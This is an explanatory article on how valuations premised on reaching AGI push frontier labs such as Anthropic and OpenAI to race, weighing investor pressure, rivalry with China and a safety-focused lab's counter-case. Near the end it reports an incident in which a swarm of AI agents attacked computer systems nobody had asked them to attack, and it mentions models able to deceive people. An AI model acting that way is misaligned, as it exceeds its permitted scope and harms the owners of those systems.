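# How AGI-Premised Valuations Shape Frontier AI Labs' Incentives to Race

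## How frontier AI labs are funded and what an AGI-premised valuation is

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are the two largest that have relied on outside investors. Google DeepMind's parent company can fund research from its other profits. Several of these labs aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, although companies and contracts define the term differently.

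Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into OpenAI and Anthropic at valuations well above what current sales would support, partly because they believe one lab will build AGI first and keep much of the profit. Critics worry that money raised on this belief pushes labs to move faster than is safe. Whether the critics are right depends partly on what investors think they are buying.

### How investors set a price

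A private company has no daily share price, so when it needs money, it negotiates a price per new share with a small group of investors. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares, old and new, gives the "post-money" valuation, which includes the cash just invested. Anthropic (2026) lists its May 2026 round as $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion. The new investors therefore got about 6.7% of the company, and the deal valued it at $900 billion before their investment. The $965 billion is calculated from the price a few investors paid for $65 billion of shares, and nobody paid that amount for the whole company.

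A listed company's valuation is also its share price times its number of shares, but the price comes from the latest trade on the stock exchange. A company usually lists its shares through an initial public offering (IPO). It files a prospectus (in the United States, a Form S-1) with the securities regulator and is legally liable for false statements in it. Banks then collect orders and agree with the company on one price for the first buyers. After that, investors trade the shares among themselves. The company receives nothing directly when the price rises, but a high price lets it sell more shares on better terms and makes the shares it gives its staff more valuable.

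Stock market prices also move for reasons that have little to do with the future of AI. Anthropic may join the Nasdaq 100 on 11 December, and JPMorgan estimates that this could lead to $12.7 billion of share purchases, some by funds that must buy whatever is in the index, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026).

A company's valuation depends on which shares are counted. One method counts only the shares outstanding now, while the "fully diluted" count adds shares that may be issued later, for example when employees exercise options. At $91.24 a share, Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at $1.2 trillion on the first count and $1.7 trillion on the second.

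### Why training needs outside money

A lab spends money on a frontier model long before it receives any revenue from it. It must secure specialised chips, data centres and electricity, and pay researchers whom its rivals also want to hire. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses much of this computing capacity, but the model is not ready to sell until the later stages are finished. By the time customers are paying for that model, the lab is usually spending on the next one.

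Anthropic is unusual in that most of its need for capital is still to come. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports from the prospectus that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. On those figures, payments from customers already covered its running costs. But Mowshowitz also put Anthropic's compute commitments, its multi-year contracts to pay for computing capacity, at roughly $800 billion, and he expects it to need more. Cirrone and Chu (2026), in *Anthropic’s $1.3 trillion debut buys time to pay down future AI bills*, estimated that the IPO money covers about the first year of compute costs.

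Anthropic's November proceeds and the cash in its prospectus total roughly $250 billion, less than a third of those commitments. The rest will have to come from future customers or investors. OpenAI appears to be further from covering its costs. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) put OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, but warned that the two companies' accounts are hard to compare.

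### The valuation formula

An AGI-premised valuation is a company price that makes sense only if the company has a real chance of building AGI and profiting from it. In its simplest form:

value = B + (p × W × s)

B is the value of the existing business, p is the chance that the company reaches AGI first, W is the value of the prize in today's money, and s is the share of the prize the company keeps after competitors, customers and governments take theirs.

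Suppose the existing business is worth $500 billion. Investors give the company a 10% chance of reaching AGI first, value the prize at $20 trillion and expect the company to keep half. The second term is then 0.10 × $20 trillion × 0.5, or $1 trillion, and the company is worth $1.5 trillion. These inputs are invented, though the total is close to Anthropic's valuation in November. If investors lower the chance to 9%, the company loses $100 billion of value, about 7% of the total, even if its existing business is unchanged. Anything that lowers p, as a late model might, therefore greatly reduces the company's valuation.

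The cost of losing a percentage point of probability depends on the odds and payoff an investor assumes, which nobody can infer from the share price. A 50% chance at a $4 trillion prize, half of it kept, also comes to $1 trillion, but a lost percentage point then costs $20 billion instead of $100 billion. Two investors can therefore agree on the price of a lab and disagree fivefold about the cost of losing that point.

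The formula also assumes that the race is winner-take-all, meaning that the first company to reach AGI will capture most of its economic value. In the formula, a lab that comes second gets only B. If second place also pays well, the formula needs another term for that payoff, and the closer the payoff is to the winner's, the less the price depends on being first.

### Where prices stand

Reports of how much Anthropic raised in November 2026 range from $81 billion to $119.5 billion. The figures are all correct but differ in what they include.

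| Reported figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $81 billion | The IPO alone: 980 million shares at $83 |
| $93.5 billion | The IPO plus 147 million extra shares that the banks had an option to buy |
| $107.3 billion | The $81 billion plus a $26 billion private sale to business partners |
| $119.5 billion | The $93.5 billion plus the same $26 billion |

The total rose from $107.3 billion to $119.5 billion when the banks used their option (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*). Of the $93.5 billion, Anthropic received $91.6 billion, and co-founders who sold some of their own shares received nearly $2 billion. The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Most of these firms make chips or rent out computing capacity, so some of the money that labs raise comes from companies that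 gain when labs buy more computing.

Anthropic's shares first traded on 19 November at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at about $97 and fell below the $83 offer price within days. On 3 December they reached a new high, and the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported a market value of $1.57 trillion at $118.86 a share (*Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高*, 2026). Later that day, at about $121.50 a share, the fully diluted value was close to $2.2 trillion.

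OpenAI is not yet publicly traded, though it has indicated that it may list in 2027. In March 2026 it raised $122 billion at a valuation of about $852 billion, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. EconoTimes gives a more recent private valuation target of $1.25 trillion, reduced from a higher one, but no investor has yet paid that price. OpenAI's annualized revenue, its current pace of sales extended over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026).

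Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion in May, against $10 billion for the whole of the previous year, as Quartz (2026) reported. Mowshowitz gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, an annual pace of about $67 billion. Dividing price by revenue gives these multiples:

| Price | Value | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May round | $965 billion | $47 billion (May) | 21 |
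| Anthropic, IPO price, fully diluted | $1.5 trillion | $67 billion (third quarter) | 22 |
| Anthropic, 3 December, shares outstanding | $1.57 trillion | $67 billion (third quarter) | 23 |
| Anthropic, 3 December, fully diluted | $2.2 trillion | $67 billion (third quarter) | 33 |
| OpenAI, March round | $852 billion | $50 billion (November) | 17 |
| OpenAI, private target | $1.25 trillion | $50 billion (November) | 25 |

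The OpenAI round predates the revenue figure beside it, so the valuation was a higher multiple of revenue when investors agreed to the price. Reuters calculated a multiple of about 40 for Anthropic from sales over the past twelve months, which are far below the current annual pace because the company is growing so fast.

### How much of the price present revenue explains

If Anthropic stopped growing today, kept 30 cents of profit from each dollar of sales and traded at 25 times its profit, it would be worth 7.5 times its revenue, or about $500 billion. That is a third of its value at the IPO price and less than a quarter of its fully diluted value on 3 December. The assumed profit margin is generous, since the company's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%.

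The remainder is a bet on growth, which need not involve AGI. On the same terms, annual revenue of $200 billion would justify $1.5 trillion. That is three times the company's present pace, which is already more than six times its 2025 revenue. An investor could have bought at $83 believing only that a growing number of businesses will pay for Claude. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Reuters that at this valuation "the growth plan is largely priced in", which could be true without AGI.

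Share prices in early December also suggest that investors care about ordinary sales. AI shares fell sharply on 4 December, and Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) linked the fall to doubts about whether AI can earn enough to justify the spending on chips and data centres. Shares in SoftBank, an early OpenAI investor, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss within one trading day, partly because of news that OpenAI had missed a revenue target. Investors who cared only about the distant payoff from AGI would have had less reason to react to one quarter's sales, unless they took weak sales as a sign that OpenAI was falling behind in the race.

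The two terms of the formula are hard to separate. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, and says the company told investors that it will lose to its rivals without it. If that is right, even Anthropic's ordinary sales depend on keeping up at the frontier, and B is less secure than the formula implies.

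Safe Superintelligence is the clearest example of a valuation in which B is almost zero. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started the company with two colleagues in 2024 to build superintelligent AI and to sell nothing before then. Press reports in April 2025 put its valuation at $32 billion. With the $20 trillion prize from the example above and half of it kept, investors could justify that price even if they thought the chance of success was only about 0.3%.

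Safe Superintelligence's valuation is entirely AGI-premised, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's are partly so. The size of that part is a matter of judgement, and anyone who argues that the AGI premise drives these two companies has to assume that it is substantial.

### Racing, delay, pause and pacing

Racing means going faster, or taking less care, than a lab would choose if no rival could overtake it. Nobody can observe what the lab would have chosen in that case, so speed alone does not prove that it is racing. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the independent evaluator METR estimated this autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR's researchers attributed much of that increase to help from AI itself, so a lab with no competitors might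 have sped up too.

A delay means starting or releasing one model later than planned while other work continues. Anthropic announced one on 30 November, eleven days after its listing. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, at least six weeks later, to improve security and alignment (getting AI systems to act in line with human values and intentions). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

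A pause goes much further, stopping the training of more capable models for a period. Amodei rejects it as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He asks instead for pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. One of his proposals would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic wanted the whole industry to pace itself together and would not do so alone. The November delay was a small step that Anthropic did take alone.

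A lab that delays one model by six weeks keeps its existing products on sale and probably stays close to the leading labs, whereas a lab that pauses alone for a long time could lose customers and fall behind. Evidence that investors accept a short delay therefore may not show that they would accept a long pause.

Views on how this money affects the labs fall roughly into three camps. Some argue that a valuation premised on AGI commits a lab to speed, because losing any ground to rivals would destroy much of the value its investors paid for. Others think the investment funds a race that would have happened anyway because of rivalry between companies and between states, and the ambitions of researchers. Anthropic and its defenders hold that a safety-focused lab can take the money, stay at the frontier and remain cautious, and that its example can lead rivals to adopt safer practices.

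## The case that these valuations commit labs to speed

A lab that sells shares on its chance of reaching AGI first has to keep that chance high, or the next investors will pay less. Critics argue that this commits labs to speed even when their founders are neither greedy nor careless. In their view, a founder who sincerely fears AI will still go faster than he thinks wise once he has taken money on those terms.

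Dave Karpf makes the case most directly. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Dario Amodei's essay calling for the industry to slow down, Karpf (2026) describes a few companies in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash" and expects the worst outcome from that race. He accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

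Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks the heads of the main AI companies would slow down if they could. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes him as saying that each of them "wants to disarm". Russell said none can do so alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its chief executive. According to NDTV, he said that some of them had admitted this in public and others had told him privately.

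Amodei concedes part of the argument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in January he called AI "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives can set off a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse.

Some former lab staff are harsher. Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September. In posts reported by Huamani (2026) in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, he said the two companies care more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was right, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026)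 in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. Coxon's and Adler's accounts are good evidence that the labs are racing, but their reported complaints are not about share prices, so the link from valuation to speed needs a separate argument.

### From a funding round to a race

Investors who pay for a 10% chance of reaching AGI first expect the lab to maintain that chance. A lab can lose a percentage point, worth $100 billion in the earlier example, when a rival releases a better model, so it has to keep improving its own models to protect its valuation. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* predicted that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might call Anthropic slow and "too safe", even if Anthropic believed it had made the right decision.

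A lower valuation hurts a lab most when it needs to raise more money. To raise $50 billion at a post-money valuation of $1.5 trillion, a lab sells 3.3% of itself. At half that valuation, it has to sell 6.7%. The lab spends the money on computing capacity to train a better model, which is its main justification for a higher valuation next time. Anthropic made a version of this argument in a 2023 pitch to investors. With most of its compute bills still to come, Anthropic may have to persuade investors again quite soon.

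Staff and early investors often still hold shares, so they too lose money if the lab falls behind. Fortune (2026) reported that as Anthropic's sales surged this spring, word spread that OpenAI's shares were less in demand on the secondary market, where existing holders sell to other investors. Researchers can also leave if their shares stop rising. Karpf writes that Anthropic's competitors are offering top engineers eight- or nine-figure pay.

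Growth may also change who works at a lab. Former employees told Nolan that Anthropic, which now has more than 5,000 staff, had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. People who joined for the mission would probably tolerate a falling share price better than people who joined because the company was going public.

When one lab raises a large round, its rivals try to match it. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, SAN reported. OpenAI's March round valued it at more than twice that, Anthropic overtook it in May, and OpenAI has since sought a still higher valuation. *Four AI giants just raised $188 billion* (Fritjofsson and Sellers, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the self-driving car company Waymo raised that sum in the first quarter, about 60% of all venture capital invested. Radical Blog, published by a venture capital firm, counts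 more than 40 new labs that raised a combined $40 billion over three years. The order of these rounds does not prove that one caused the next, since investors were becoming keener on AI companies in general. But a lab that chose not to raise would have faced rivals with far more money for compute.

A lab that left the race at this point would have to accept a lower valuation and lose staff to companies whose shares were still rising. It might also fail to raise another round while still owing money for computing capacity. Its rivals would carry on, so its exit might make the world little safer. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, compares the labs' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if both held back but neither dares to do so first. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he adds that OpenAI and Anthropic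 were both preparing trillion-dollar listings in September, and that the likely market reaction discouraged even sincere executives from slowing down.

Most of this argument depends on the lab needing more outside money. A company that could fund itself entirely from sales could ignore a low share price for years. Anthropic's sales already cover its running costs, so the argument applies to it mainly because of its compute commitments.

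### What a valuation adds to older warnings

Researchers described parts of this mechanism before any lab had such a valuation. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) observed that companies were competing for a limited pool of talented researchers while states announced plans to lead the world in AI. They warned that either the race itself or the language of racing could reward cutting corners on safety.

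Their warning about language matters here because a lab raising money has a reason to tell investors that there is a race and that it can win. Companies have also told governments that there is a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on later work that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, describes technology companies promoting the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings.

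Three researchers then at OpenAI set out the economic reasoning. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from the cost of developing AI responsibly, which includes testing systems before release and being willing to delay or abandon them. This takes time, so it costs a company most when being first is worth most. If one company cuts its safety work to go faster, it improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. Once they have all done so, they are in roughly the same order as before but are building more dangerous systems. (A later section covers the formal models of such races.)

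Drug companies also gain from selling early, but competition does not lead them to cut safety testing in the same way. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure make drug companies bear more of the cost when their products do harm.

They also admit that AI may offer no great advantage to the first mover. A company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and wait until the rules are clearer, and in some industries that helps more than being first. If AI is like those industries, labs gain less from speed and the argument weakens. Investors who pay an AGI-premised price are betting that being first matters more in AI, but they could be wrong.

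A lab might want to reach AGI first even without outside investors, because the prize would be just as large. But a valuation makes the losses from falling behind immediate. If a lab with a share price lost ground in 2026, its shareholders and staff could lose part of the expected prize in a day, and the lab would find its next funding round harder to raise. Without a share price, the lab might not learn how much it had lost until somebody built AGI.

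### Wanting speed and being unable to stop

Critics often fail to distinguish the claim that these valuations make labs want to go faster from the claim that they make it hard for labs to stop. Either could be true without the other. A founder who controls his company and needs no more money might race eagerly but remain free to stop. Russell describes executives in the opposite position, who would like to slow down but cannot. Karpf's criticism of Amodei is mostly about what Amodei wants, because it treats the stock market listing as something he could have postponed.

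If valuations push labs to move faster, labs should rarely give up commercial advantages they could have kept, and investors should object when they do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has "at many points" sacrificed revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In a passage Lockwood quotes in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, Amodei also points to the long safety reports Anthropic publishes with its models, which take effort it could have spent on commercial advantage. These are a chief executive's accounts of his own company, and a lab could make all these sacrifices and still move faster than it would have without investors.

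*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose on news of its November delay. That rise also counts somewhat against the claim that these valuations commit labs to speed. Comparing similar labs would provide stronger evidence. If labs whose price depends little on AGI moved just as fast as the others, the valuation would probably not be what drives the others.

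To refute the claim that labs cannot stop, a leading lab would have to pause for many months and keep its chief executive, most of its staff and its access to funding. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests an easier test for Anthropic, which is whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after the company missed a revenue target.

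Russell's claim that investors would fire a chief executive who slowed down fits Anthropic poorly. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the company's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and that an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. Outside shareholders cannot vote Amodei out on their own. They can still sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, and staff can leave.

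That sort of pressure can overturn a board's decision. OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He returned four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, so the episode is only indirect evidence of what would happen to a board that tried to slow a lab down.

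Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development in September, even if it reduced growth. This fits the critics' view, because people in a prisoner's dilemma would want everyone to slow down together, and could sincerely say so while each still felt unable to go first. Altman also said that weekend that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's listing. This is harder for the critics to explain, because the delay put off a chance to raise money, but OpenAI had weaker finances than its main rival and may have had other reasons to wait.

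### Shareholders also lose from a disaster

One objection is that a disaster would ruin the shareholders too. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies that might face lawsuits, new regulation or lost customers have a financial reason to be careful, and Askell and colleagues accept that such pressures normally make products safer.

They answer that much of the harm would fall on people who are neither shareholders nor customers. A company can pay for damage only until its money runs out. Its owners lose no more from a disaster ten times larger than the one that bankrupts it, so they have little financial reason to worry about the difference.

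If the $1.5 trillion lab from the previous section could raise its chance of reaching AGI first from 10% to 11% by skipping some safety tests, its value would rise to $1.6 trillion. Suppose skipping the tests also added a one-percentage-point chance of a disaster that would wipe out the company and do $30 trillion of damage to everyone else. The added risk would cost shareholders $16 billion on average, far less than the $100 billion they would gain, while costing everyone else $300 billion. On these invented figures, shareholders would lose by skipping the tests only if doing so raised the risk of disaster by more than about six percentage points.

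Karpf wants regulators to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause, which would shift some of the cost back to shareholders. Liability works less well for the largest disasters, because no court can collect more than the company and its insurers have.

The critics' answer is weaker for a disaster that kills everyone, since shareholders presumably value their lives more than their shares. Shareholders might still favour speed if they expected a rival to build something as dangerous anyway. Askell and colleagues allow that a company could consider its own system worse than no system at all, yet release it because it feared a rival's system more. A lab in that position would have a reason to race even without investors.

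## The case that investment finances a race with other causes

Many people in and around the labs think the race would continue even if every investor left. In their view, founders and governments set out to build AGI for their own reasons, and investors later funded a race that had already begun. High valuations would then be a result of the race, and a lab that gave up its investors would still face pressure to hurry.

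### Reasons to race without a share price

OpenAI's founding fits this view. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival. That May, in an email to Elon Musk that a lawsuit later made public, he reasoned that nobody could stop AI, so someone other than Google should build it first. He and Musk founded OpenAI that December, as Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) recounts. OpenAI started as a non-profit with no shares to sell, so its founders had no valuation to protect.

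Many other researchers also wanted to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a count of 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, when no lab had a valuation like today's. This is good evidence that people would try to build AGI without such valuations, but not that they would move as fast as they do now.

Dario Amodei gives personal reasons for working on AI. He joined the field in 2014 hoping that it would speed up medical research, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that all of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge suggests that getting rich is not their main motive, but they still have a reason to care about the share price, because a higher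 price would give them more money for the causes they support.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030 (Mok, 2026, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*). Someone who believes that has little reason to build it unless they also believe that others will build it anyway and do it worse.

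Researchers in China reason similarly about American labs. Liu Shengyu, who writes low-level code for AI chips at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, expects AI to match his own work within a year. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a September blog post in which he says that if he slowed down, other companies' models would end his career anyway, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also says he especially does not want Anthropic to control AGI, and he stays at DeepSeek because it gives its models away. These reasons do not depend on DeepSeek's valuation.

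Labs also compete for customers, as other software companies do. A business that pays for a coding assistant can switch when a rival releases a better one. The risk of losing customers is a financial motive, but it concerns the existing business, the B in the valuation formula, and would remain if investors stopped paying for the chance of AGI.

### The argument from rivalry with China

Amodei has argued for nearly two years that stopping would hand the lead to authoritarian states. In an early 2025 ChinaTalk interview, he called the claim that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down "absolutely correct". In January 2026 he wrote that if every company in the democracies agreed to slow down, authoritarian states "would simply keep going". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* that June, he compared a country with powerful AI facing a country three years behind to Second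 World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

Altman has also presented the race as one between democracies and authoritarians, most recently in July, according to *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026). In May 2025 he asked the US Senate for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, 2025).

Some investors also treat the race as something that exists whatever investors do. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI is that "China wins global AI dominance". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later started an investment fund, wrote in June 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. Both the firm and Aschenbrenner stand to gain if governments believe these claims.

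Governments have their own reasons to race. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They put competition between states first and describe the danger as a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe.

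Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject the case for a national race but set it out carefully. They say it rests on four assumptions:

- Someone can build AGI soon.
- Whoever controls it alone will be able to dominate everyone else.
- A country's security depends on who that is.
- Some other country is racing, or soon will be.

They then give each of two countries 3 points if neither races and 2 points if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing scores higher whatever the other country does, with 4 points instead of 3 if the other holds back and 2 instead of 0 if it races. The countries face the same prisoner's dilemma as the labs. This reasoning doesn't involve investors, and a government laboratory funded entirely by taxes would face the same choice.

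The two philosophers reply that racing raises the risk of several catastrophes for the winner too, including loss of control over AI and a preventive war by the losing side. They accept that a country might be right to race if its rival were certain to. But they think such certainty is implausible, and that a country can influence its rival's choice through deterrence and offers of cooperation.

### How much of the speed China explains

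It is unclear whether China is racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues find that its public statements and behavior do not obviously suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. They also note that the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government set on winning a race would be unlikely to do. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". People at American labs may still sincerely believe the story and act on it, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story spreads.

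If China is racing, American labs can slow down only as far as their lead allows. Amodei made this argument about companies in democracies in September, when he warned that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" (quoted in Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). Chinese models trail by months, according to *America First*, a newsletter article mtslive published this summer. Huxiu reported that Altman said in October that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than any Chinese company's best.

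A lead of several months easily allows for Anthropic's six-week delay, but not for a much longer slowdown. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk, which is probably more time than the lead allows unless China slows too. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead, that the United States should pause AI research first, to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

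The lead might also shrink less than Amodei fears. The newsletter's author points out that Chinese labs seem to learn partly from the outputs of American models, so slower American progress could slow Chinese progress too. He admits this is speculation, and nobody has measured how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from American ones.

A short Chinese lead may matter less than a long one. Amodei assumes a three-year gap in his comparison with medieval swordsmen. Bauschard asks how a small advantage in models would become military domination without the factories, energy and trained engineers to use it. Amodei's argument is stronger if recursive self-improvement can turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one. Anyone who doubts that it can should also doubt that a short delay would be a national disaster.

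Rivalry with China also explains little of the competition between American labs. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all started their next models a month late, the American lead would shrink by at most a month and their order would stay the same. Each is reluctant to delay alone mainly because of the other two. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the real race to AGI is between mostly American companies and "is being run against each other". In his January essay, Amodei also treated the two rivalries separately, proposing chip export restrictions to slow China, and common laws and industry standards to manage the race among companies in democracies. Fear of China is a serious argument against a long American pause, but a poor reason for one American lab to rush to beat another by a few weeks.

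### Three senses in which money could cause racing

People who disagree about whether money causes the race often mean different things by "cause". Money could start the race, so that no lab would be racing without it. It could change the race's speed, by paying for more computing capacity or by rewarding labs that take less care. It could also keep a lab in the race by making it too costly to stop once the lab wants to.

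A hypothetical researcher starts a lab because she fears that a careless rival will build AGI, and she would have done so on a small grant. Investors then give her $10 billion, and she trains in one year a model that would otherwise have taken her four. Later she decides that the work is too dangerous, but by then she owes $50 billion for computing capacity, and her best staff will leave if their shares collapse. She entered the race out of fear, but the investment made her faster and made it hard for her to stop.

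Amodei's position is close to this. He denies that money started the race, writing in January that the invention of the transistor probably made powerful AI inevitable. But he accepts that commercial incentives make the race more dangerous, and in November he called the commercial race to the bottom "very real". He also partly accepts that money makes the race hard to stop, since his "glittering prize" warning was about trillions of dollars a year standing in the way of restraint. The warning concerns governments trying to restrain the whole industry, and leaves open whether investors could prevent one company from stopping.

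Evidence that founders had other motives in 2015 counts only against the claim that money started the race. The critics in the previous section mostly argued that valuations make labs move faster and make it hard for them to stop, which could be true even if the founders never cared about money. Karpf comes closer to saying that money started the race. He writes that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that the path of any emerging technology "bends toward money".

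Defenders of the financing view therefore need to explain why labs would be just as fast, and just as unable to stop, without these investors. They can say that other companies would have paid for the same research, and that rivals, not investors, keep labs from stopping. Amodei wrote in January that if one company does not build powerful AI, "others will do so nearly as fast". A lab that believes this may be able to stop but see no point in it. From outside, it would look the same as a lab whose investors would not let it stop. But freeing it from its investors would not change its behavior, whereas a binding agreement among all the labs might.

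### Whether the race would survive without outside capital

The main objection to the financing view is that very few companies could afford to race without investors. Anthropic and OpenAI could not have trained models at today's frontier without outside capital, however strongly their staff believed in AGI.

The usual reply is that the remaining companies would race among themselves. Meta, like Google, can pay for research with profits from its other businesses. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* in August that people will be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years", and that a defining question is who will have access to it. PPC Land, a marketing news site, put Meta's quarterly advertising revenue at $59.36 billion. At that rate, Meta takes in more in three quarters than the $141 billion Anthropic had raised before listing, though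 that revenue also has to cover its other costs.

The reply shows that some race would probably survive, but not that it would be as fast. Google and Meta now face two well-funded rivals that exist only because investors paid for them. With fewer competitors close behind, each might feel less need to hurry, and a small group would find it easier to agree on limits. (A later section compares labs with different sources of funding.)

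The reply also assumes that rich companies and governments would want AGI just as much if nobody were raising money on the promise of it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that talk of an AGI arms race itself justifies aggressive investment, and cites Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project that President Trump endorsed, as an example. If so, the companies that promoted the idea of a race with China to officials in Washington may also have made it easier to raise money. Without those companies, officials might have taken longer to see AGI as something to win.

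Governments have now heard the argument, however, and could fund a race themselves. Public funding would remove the shareholders and the pressure from a falling share price, but it would not necessarily make the race safer. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to increase secrecy and hinder public debate about the risks. A listed company at least has to describe some of those risks in a prospectus.

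## The case that a safety-focused lab can raise this money and stay cautious

Dario Amodei thinks a lab can take investors' money, compete at the frontier and still leave the world safer than if the lab had never existed. He calls this theory the race to the top.

The case starts from the claim that safety researchers need highly capable models to study. Amodei wrote in September that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time could not act on their own or deceive people to any significant degree. Studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a lot about what goes wrong, but a lab needs a lot of capital to train them.

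Outsiders can do some of this research without building a frontier model. METR investigated an incident at OpenAI this summer in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. But an outside evaluator depends on the lab for access and cannot easily test whether training the model differently would have prevented the problem.

In November, Amodei described how a careful lab's practices spread to its rivals. Other companies can adopt its safety methods once it publishes them. Its detailed risk reports help the public and governments oversee the whole industry. And if talented people prefer to work at the careful lab, rivals have to match its practices to compete for staff.

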